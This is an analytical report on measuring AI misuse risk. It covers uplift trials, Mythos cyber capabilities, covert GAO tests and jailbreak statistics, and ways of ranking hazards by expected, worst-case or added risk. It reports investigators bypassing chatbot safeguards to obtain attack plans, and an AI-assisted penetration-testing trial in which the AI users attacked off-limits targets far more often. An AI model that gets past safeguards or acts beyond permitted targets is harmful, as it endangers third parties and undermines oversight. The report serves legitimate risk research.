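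Newer models have not clearly changed this. In tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, biology experts gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment, objects that much of it may depend on fewer than ten experts. Anthropic found it hard to say whether the model could significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons, so the company applies the safeguards as if the model could.

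The same tests suggest that AI helps people more if they can already spot its mistakes. The model presented guesses as figures and made scaling errors. Users who knew how to challenge it caught these mistakes, while others carried them forward.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that a small relative gain for a capable group can matter more than a large one for a beginner. Suppose AI doubles a lone novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and raises a well-equipped team's chance from 40% to 44%. The team's relative gain is only 10%, but its chance rises by 4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the novice. A trial with novices would not measure the team's gain. It would also miss employees with legitimate access to a laboratory, who can get round controls that stop everyone else.

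### A hacking trial with a coding agent

Cybersecurity trials can resemble real attacks more closely, because test networks and company networks run much the same software. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired them by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent, Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone then had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network.

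| | With AI | Without AI | AI agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the highest individual score (158) belonged to someone without AI. The share of people who got inside the network was 50 percentage points higher with AI, with a rough 95% interval of 24 to 76 points, ignoring the pairing. This is far stronger evidence of uplift than any result from the biology laboratory, and the tool was a general coding tool much like the one in the running example. However, the participants were trained, and they worked in a test network where no defender was trying to remove them.

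The agent alone scored higher than the average person in either group. It found many weaknesses in the outer part of the network but never reached the internal network. A benchmark that counted weaknesses would have ranked the agent alone above most of the people who got inside with its help. Testing a model by itself can therefore understate how much it helps a skilled person, although in the biology trials such tests overstated the help to beginners.

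The last row of the table concerns a hazard unrelated to hostile intent. The researchers told all participants which targets were off limits. Participants with AI made 505 attempts on those targets and participants without it made 8, though four people accounted for most of the 505. The coding agent's vendor could also see attempts on off-limits targets when an honest customer asks the agent to check their own company's security.

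### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

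Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and distinguished two abilities an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was similar. Others had relied on tests that were too easy to distinguish the two models.

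The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations to secure their software. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use, so these organisations probably searched much harder. If they spent four times as much on searching in May as in 2025, they found about a tenth fewer flaws per dollar. Epoch AI also cites the maintainers of curl, a heavily tested program that other AI tools had already checked, in which Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere the model saved people time by raising fewer false alarms than earlier models and better judging which flaws were serious.

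An attacker needs both to find flaws and to write exploits for them. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, writing exploits may have been the main bottleneck, so progress in that ability alone could be as dangerous as the advance first seemed. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The harm therefore depends partly on how quickly defenders install updates, which no test of the model measures.

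### Safeguards and usable information

Public chatbots have safeguards, which many uplift trials remove. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tested whether the safeguards would stop them. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators randomly assigned two of the four most used platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) to each scenario, and did not disclose which platform produced which results.

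All four platforms produced information that GAO considered feasible, each in under 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards responded at some point, but the investigators bypassed them. GAO then checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and expert interviews, and asked experts which parts it could safely test.

These results show that safeguards on leading products could fail against a determined user. GAO ran only one scenario on each platform, so the results don't show how often the safeguards fail. They also can't show uplift, because no second team planned the same attacks with a search engine. The team got usable information but didn't have to obtain materials, build anything or avoid the police, and these steps stop many would-be attackers.

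The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives more recent figures for the chance that a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds. For help with biological weapons, the chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% and 5.7%, respectively. If attempts were independent, someone who made 24 would have about an even chance of getting past Astra's biological safeguards at least once (1 − 0.971²⁴ ≈ 0.51).

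However, attempts are far from independent. In Gray Swan's public contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages broke a model's safeguards, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, so almost all of them would have succeeded if every message had the same 2.8% chance. Some of those who failed may have given up early, but skill clearly matters too. Safeguards seem to stop most people and slow down the others, which would reduce harm from casual misuse more than harm from experts.

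The tracker measures whether safeguards hold. Its percentage is the same whether a failed safeguard leads to correct instructions or to wrong ones stated confidently. It also doesn't measure how many people try to get past the safeguards, or whether the provider suspends them after repeated attempts.

### How the tests compare with recorded misuse

Capability tests have predicted misuse best in hacking. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, AI helped people get further into networks, but the AI agent working alone did not get into any. CISA and the NCSC report that real attackers who use AI work faster against familiar weaknesses. Anthropic's misuse report describes serious break-ins in which a person directed every step.

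In biology, there is no public sign of the large increase in capable novices that written tests would suggest, and even Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists. A forecast based on the laboratory trial would have been more cautious, and so far it fits the record better.

Tests of dangerous capabilities predict harm least well for ordinary crime. Scams and faked images make up a large share of reported incidents, and most need no more ability than models had years ago. The number of these incidents depends on how many people want money and how easily they can reach victims. In the quantified models of cyber risk, too, an AI model's ability is only one influence on factors such as the number of gangs and the loss from each attack.

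A test seems to predict harm better when it includes more of the attack. An eight-hour break-in test includes much of a real break-in, whereas a written exam covers only a small part of a biological attack. This is a reason to prefer realistic trials with people over benchmark scores, although the trials take months and the models change in the meantime.

### Why few attacks have come to light

In October 2026, Casper and his co-authors wrote a pre-mortem about the first major terrorist attack with AI, which was still hypothetical. Critics of the developers' approach can cite the absence of such an attack as evidence of low risk, while developers can cite it as evidence that their safeguards work. Investigators could also be missing attacks, or attackers could still be preparing. Each explanation would need different evidence to support it.

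| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The risk is low | People with current models and no safeguards still fail at the practical steps, and few people try |
| Safeguards work | Misuse is rarer on protected models than on equally capable unprotected ones, and blocked users don't succeed elsewhere |
| Detection is poor | Investigators who re-examine old cases find AI use that they had missed |
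| Attacks take time | Attacks appear long after the release of the models that helped with them |

The absence of rare events is, on its own, weak evidence that their rate is low. If AI-assisted attacks happened once a year on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Three years without a known case therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly one a year. If investigators recognised only a third of these attacks as AI-assisted, they couldn't rule out a rate of nearly three a year.

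Poor detection is the easiest of the four to measure. A developer could have its own testers misuse the model under false names and count how many of them its monitors catch. It could also compare two lists of real cases. Suppose a developer finds 40 companies attacked with its model, the firms that clean up after break-ins find 30, and 6 are on both lists. The developer has caught a fifth of the firms' cases, so its 40 are probably about a fifth of all cases, which would put the total near 200. This estimate is too low if the developer and the firms tend to notice the same obvious attacks. In hacking, poor detection already looks like a large part of the explanation, given the gap between Anthropic's bans and the few attacks in public databases.

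Harm may also lag behind capability. Criminals and lone activists were using AI agents in the same way as spies within nine months of Anthropic's first disclosure. Biological misuse would probably take longer, since most novices in the laboratory trial had not finished even simplified tasks after eight weeks. To measure the delay, investigators would need to record which model an attacker used and when the preparation began, but few incident reports include either.

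If little misuse has been observed, it is hard to tell whether safeguards are working or the risk is low, because people who choose an unprotected model may differ from those who don't. The release of a capable open-weight model offers a rough natural experiment. If misuse rises soon afterwards among people whom other providers had blocked, the safeguards were probably holding them back. If it doesn't, either the practical difficulty of causing harm was stopping them or nobody is detecting what they do on their own computers, so the comparison works only where detection is good.

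## Should expected harm, the worst case or added risk decide the ranking?

Two analysts who agree on the probability and loss of every hazard can still rank the hazards differently because they disagree about what the ranking is for.

One option is to rank hazards by expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, defines AI risk this way. Because losses add up, a company that faces many hazards every year, and can fix each at about the same cost, will lose least on average if it first fixes the hazards with the largest expected losses.

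A low average loss doesn't help an organisation that can't survive a bad year. A vendor with $50 million in the bank could cover a $10 million loss several times over, but a $100 billion loss would bankrupt it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard technique for estimating how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability. The same reasoning applies to societies, which can repair the damage from a small accident and learn from it, but could do neither after some disasters. That is the argument for ranking catastrophic and irreversible harms first, even when they are unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum adds that such harms may come with too little warning for developers to react.

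Ranking by added risk leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. Safeguards on an AI system can do little about attacks that people would carry out without it, so the added risk is roughly the most harm those safeguards can prevent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, generally prefer this measure for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks.

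### Two hazards in two different orders

For example, hazard X could be a large fraud against one bank, and hazard Y could be an attack that shuts down a country's payment system.

| | Hazard X | Hazard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Yearly chance with AI | 50% | 0.01% |
| Yearly chance without AI | 20% | 0.009% |
| Expected yearly loss with AI | $5 million | $10 million |
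| Expected yearly loss without AI | $2 million | $9 million |
| Added by AI | $3 million | $1 million |

Y leads on expected loss and on the worst case, but X leads on added risk. Which order is more useful depends on who is using the ranking. A government considering backups for the payment system should count the whole $10 million, because backups help against attackers with and without AI. An AI developer can do very little about $9 million of that loss. If its safeguards work equally well against both hazards, starting with X will prevent three times as much harm as starting with Y.

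Added risk is the difference between two estimates, so it is sensitive to errors in either. If the chance of Y without AI were 0.006% instead of 0.009%, AI would add $4 million and Y would rank first again. Those chances mean about once in 17,000 years and once in 11,000 years, and nobody can tell those rates apart for an event that has never happened. Murray and colleagues rely heavily on past frequencies for their estimates without AI, which is reasonable for a hazard like X but not for one like Y. Expected loss has a similar weakness, since Y would drop below X if its chance with AI were 0.004%.

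Ranking hazards by their worst case avoids relying on tiny probabilities, but anyone who can imagine a bigger disaster can push it to the top of the list. The Frontier Model Forum limits this by asking for a credible pathway to the harm.

Added risk can mislead when expressed as a relative increase, such as AI making X 2.5 times as likely and Y only about 11% more likely. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a hazard that could not exist without AI, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, the baseline is zero, so added risk and expected harm are equal. The Delphi panel estimated no baseline, so its ranking can't be converted to added risk.

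Sometimes an organisation can measure only how an AI system compares with the process it would replace. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, consider organisations that don't know how often either makes mistakes, because the true outcomes come late, cost too much to check or can't be known. A customer of the coding agent may not know how many flaws its own developers leave in their code, but it could still give reviewers a mixed sample of the agent's work and the developers' work and see which they complain about more.

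### Limits on risk in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries often compare a hazard with a fixed limit before they rank it against other hazards. American aviation has one limit, which is one disastrous failure in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry has two limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

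Between two such lines, operators in many industries must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this rule, which comes from a British law of 1974, they must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose hazard Y fell between the lines and a safeguard would cut its chance by a fifth, saving $2 million a year on average. If the safeguard cost $3 million a year, it would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but an operator under ALARP would probably have to buy it. The operator could refuse if it cost $200 million a year. The rule doesn't specify where between $3 million and $200 million the duty ends, and critics complain that it is vague and encourages too much caution.

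Limits used this way combine two of the principles. Hazards above the upper limit come first whatever the cost, those between the limits are weighed against each other for funding, and those below the lower limit can wait.

The Dutch nuclear industry combines expected harm and the worst case in a single formula. Its yearly limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. For each tenfold rise in deaths, the permitted chance falls a hundredfold. Y's loss is 10,000 times as large as X's, so if a 50% chance of X were just tolerable, a rule based on expected loss would allow a 1 in 20,000 chance of Y. A rule that scaled like the Dutch one would allow only a 1 in 200 million chance.

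An AI regulator can't simply copy a risk limit from another industry, because the limits vary so much. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly chance that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs and benefits. Shipping regulators did weigh them, but they took the acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since it may leave out much of the value of a scientific advance.

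The effect of a limit also depends on how finely people divide the hazards. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old three. If the coding agent's vendor lists planted instructions separately for email, web pages and outside packages in its risk register, each entry could pass a limit that the three together would fail, and the vendor might not notice. Merging or splitting entries can change a ranking in the same way.

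### Thresholds for intolerable risk from AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) offered them a template in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. The paper's definition of intolerable risk is much wider than most developers' lists. Besides threats to public safety, it includes inequality, economic loss, unwelcome changes to a society's values and severe harm to human rights. The paper treats these risks as absolute, so developers must make every reasonable effort to avoid them, whatever the benefits.

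The recommended thresholds partly depend on added risk, although this sounds like ranking purely by the worst case. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers, technical manuals and internet archives. A model that could describe a terrible weapon, but no better than those sources do, would not cross it.

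Raman and colleagues deliberately set the thresholds early. For an open-weight model, they suggest a limit about halfway to the level of a human expert, because users can remove the model's safeguards and the developer can't take it back. They concede that it might be tolerable for novices to know about such weapons if almost none of them could use one successfully. But they had no reliable estimate of that chance, so they chose the stricter limit. Evidence like the laboratory trial with novices in the previous section could justify relaxing it, but only for models like those in the trial.

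They also warn against limits that are too strict. If any detectable increase in ability counted as intolerable, a company would have a reason not to look very hard for one. They suggest starting with hazards that have few defences. Companies can repair software faster and more cheaply than governments can build physical defences against a biological attack, so the limit for biology may need to come earlier. None of the three principles directly accounts for the strength of defences, which seems a good way to separate two hazards that otherwise rank equally.

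Koessler and colleagues want thresholds defined by the harm itself. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Such thresholds can use the same unit for hacking and for biology. With capability thresholds alone, a company could accept far more risk in one field than in the other without knowing it.

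Someone has to estimate the risk, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, which would make the total harder to manipulate. Even so, they recommend for now that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds. That seems right, because the range of losses in the ransomware study was so wide that a limit set anywhere inside it would give the company very little guidance.

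### Added to what?

The most influential case for added risk came from a dispute about open-weight models. Critics had argued that such models could help people write scams, spread disinformation or make biological weapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that these models should be judged by how much risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models or a web search. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly shown how much risk open models add. The amount matters because restricting open models also has drawbacks, including less competition and less outside research on how models work.

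The comparison takes six steps, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists them. For scam emails written with an open model, they might go as follows:

1. Specify the threat: who sends the emails, and to whom?
2. Find out how much fraud of this kind happens without open models.
3. Find out which defences exist already, such as spam filters and checks by banks.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the fraud.
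5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence too weak to say how much risk open models add in most cases. They did not conclude that the models are safe. The evidence has since improved less than one might hope, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with what was available before.

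Added risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers are inconsistent in saying which they use. They worry that with the newer baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

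Suppose some disaster had a 1% yearly chance before modern AI, and a company will release any model that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points. Ten models come out in succession, and each adds 0.4 points. Every model passes when compared with the one before it, but after the tenth, the yearly chance is 5%. If the company had compared each model with the fixed 1% baseline instead, it would not have released the second one, which brings the total addition to 0.8 points.

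A fixed baseline has its own problem, because conditions change after it is set. If nine such models are already available, holding back a tenth won't remove the 3.6 points they have added. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that a static standard could handicap a careful developer while others use weaker safeguards. But the older baseline measures how much the risk has grown overall, while the newer one measures how much this release adds. A developer that has estimated one could usually report the other with little extra work. Alaga and Chen's main request is only that developers make clear which baseline they are using, and OpenAI's "net new" criterion at least does that.

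The moving baseline is particularly risky for open models because an open release raises it permanently, whereas a provider can withdraw a closed model within hours. Raman and colleagues therefore reject judging a new open model against the developer's previous one, which they call a slippery slope.

Using a competitor's model as the baseline is the most disputed choice. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did this explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI could relax its safeguards in response to a rival's less protected model only if it announced the change, remained more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

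The reasoning is that a terrorist who can already get help from the rival's model gains nothing from a second one. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gets no extra benefit from using both. The company must also judge the rival's abilities and safeguards correctly, which is hard when it is often unsure about its own.

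The reasoning fails completely for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose weak safeguards lead to 10 injuries per million users and strong ones to 2. If a company with 50 million users drops to its rival's standard, injuries among its users rise from 100 to 500, even though its product is no worse than one already on the market. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

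*marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, rejects the whole idea of judging a hazard by the risk it adds. Its example is a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and it objects to the notion that other people's dangerous work makes one's own more acceptable. But a correct calculation of added risk supports the critic here. If a second laboratory is equally careless, the monthly chance of a pandemic from at least one of them is 1.99%, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. Discounting the second laboratory's risk because the first exists would wrongly treat their accidents as substitutes for each other.

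The critic gives a better example in the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*. Someone had suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's added risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The critic replied with a case of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause the harm. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. Without one of them it would still be 96%, so each adds just 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, and it looks even smaller if the others are more dangerous. This is a serious objection to using added risk alone to decide what is acceptable, but a weaker one to using it to decide which hazard a developer should work on first.

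### Harms without a common scale

The comparisons so far have been in dollars, deaths or probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI can also cause discrimination, loss of privacy and loss of trust, and that these harms may not be comparable with economic or physical harm.

In hazard Z, also invented, a customer uses the coding agent to write software that screens job applications, and the software wrongly rejects 2,000 women a year. To rank Z against X and Y, the vendor needs to put a dollar value on each wrongful rejection. At $1,000, the yearly harm is $2 million and Z ranks last. Z passes X at $2,500 and Y at $5,000, so at $10,000 it ranks first, with a yearly harm of $20 million. The vendor can't find the right value by testing, because it depends on how much people think unfair treatment matters.

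One response is to refuse to put a price on rights and treat them as limits, so that a product that discriminates has to change even if tolerating the discrimination would cost little. This suits clear violations, which the law often forbids already. It helps less with ranking, because almost any large system treats some group slightly worse than another, and the vendor can't fix every difference first. Another response is to score money, injuries and rights separately and combine the scores with explicit weights. The weights are still a value judgement, but other people can see them and object.

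Such calculations can account for fairness without putting a price on it, as some existing limits do. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter limits on the risk to people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

Preventing catastrophes and protecting rights also conflict less than they seem to. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) observe that disasters often hurt disadvantaged people most, and that harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe when they happen to enough people. A faulty screening program that rejects 2,000 women is a local injustice, but if thousands of employers used it, it could shut large numbers of women out of work, which any list of severe harms ought to include.

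Somebody still has to choose the weights, and companies are badly placed to do it because they receive much of the benefit while other people bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. They add that one answer may not suit every country, because damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poorer one. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, says deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires an inclusive public discussion.

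The coding agent's vendor has to rank its hazards before that discussion is over. The women whom the screening software rejects are not its customers, so nobody in its meetings is likely to speak for them unless the vendor invites someone who will. The vendor can also publish the dollar values at which the ranking changes. A reader who thinks a wrongful rejection is worse than a $5,000 loss will then know that, by their own values, the vendor should deal with Z first.
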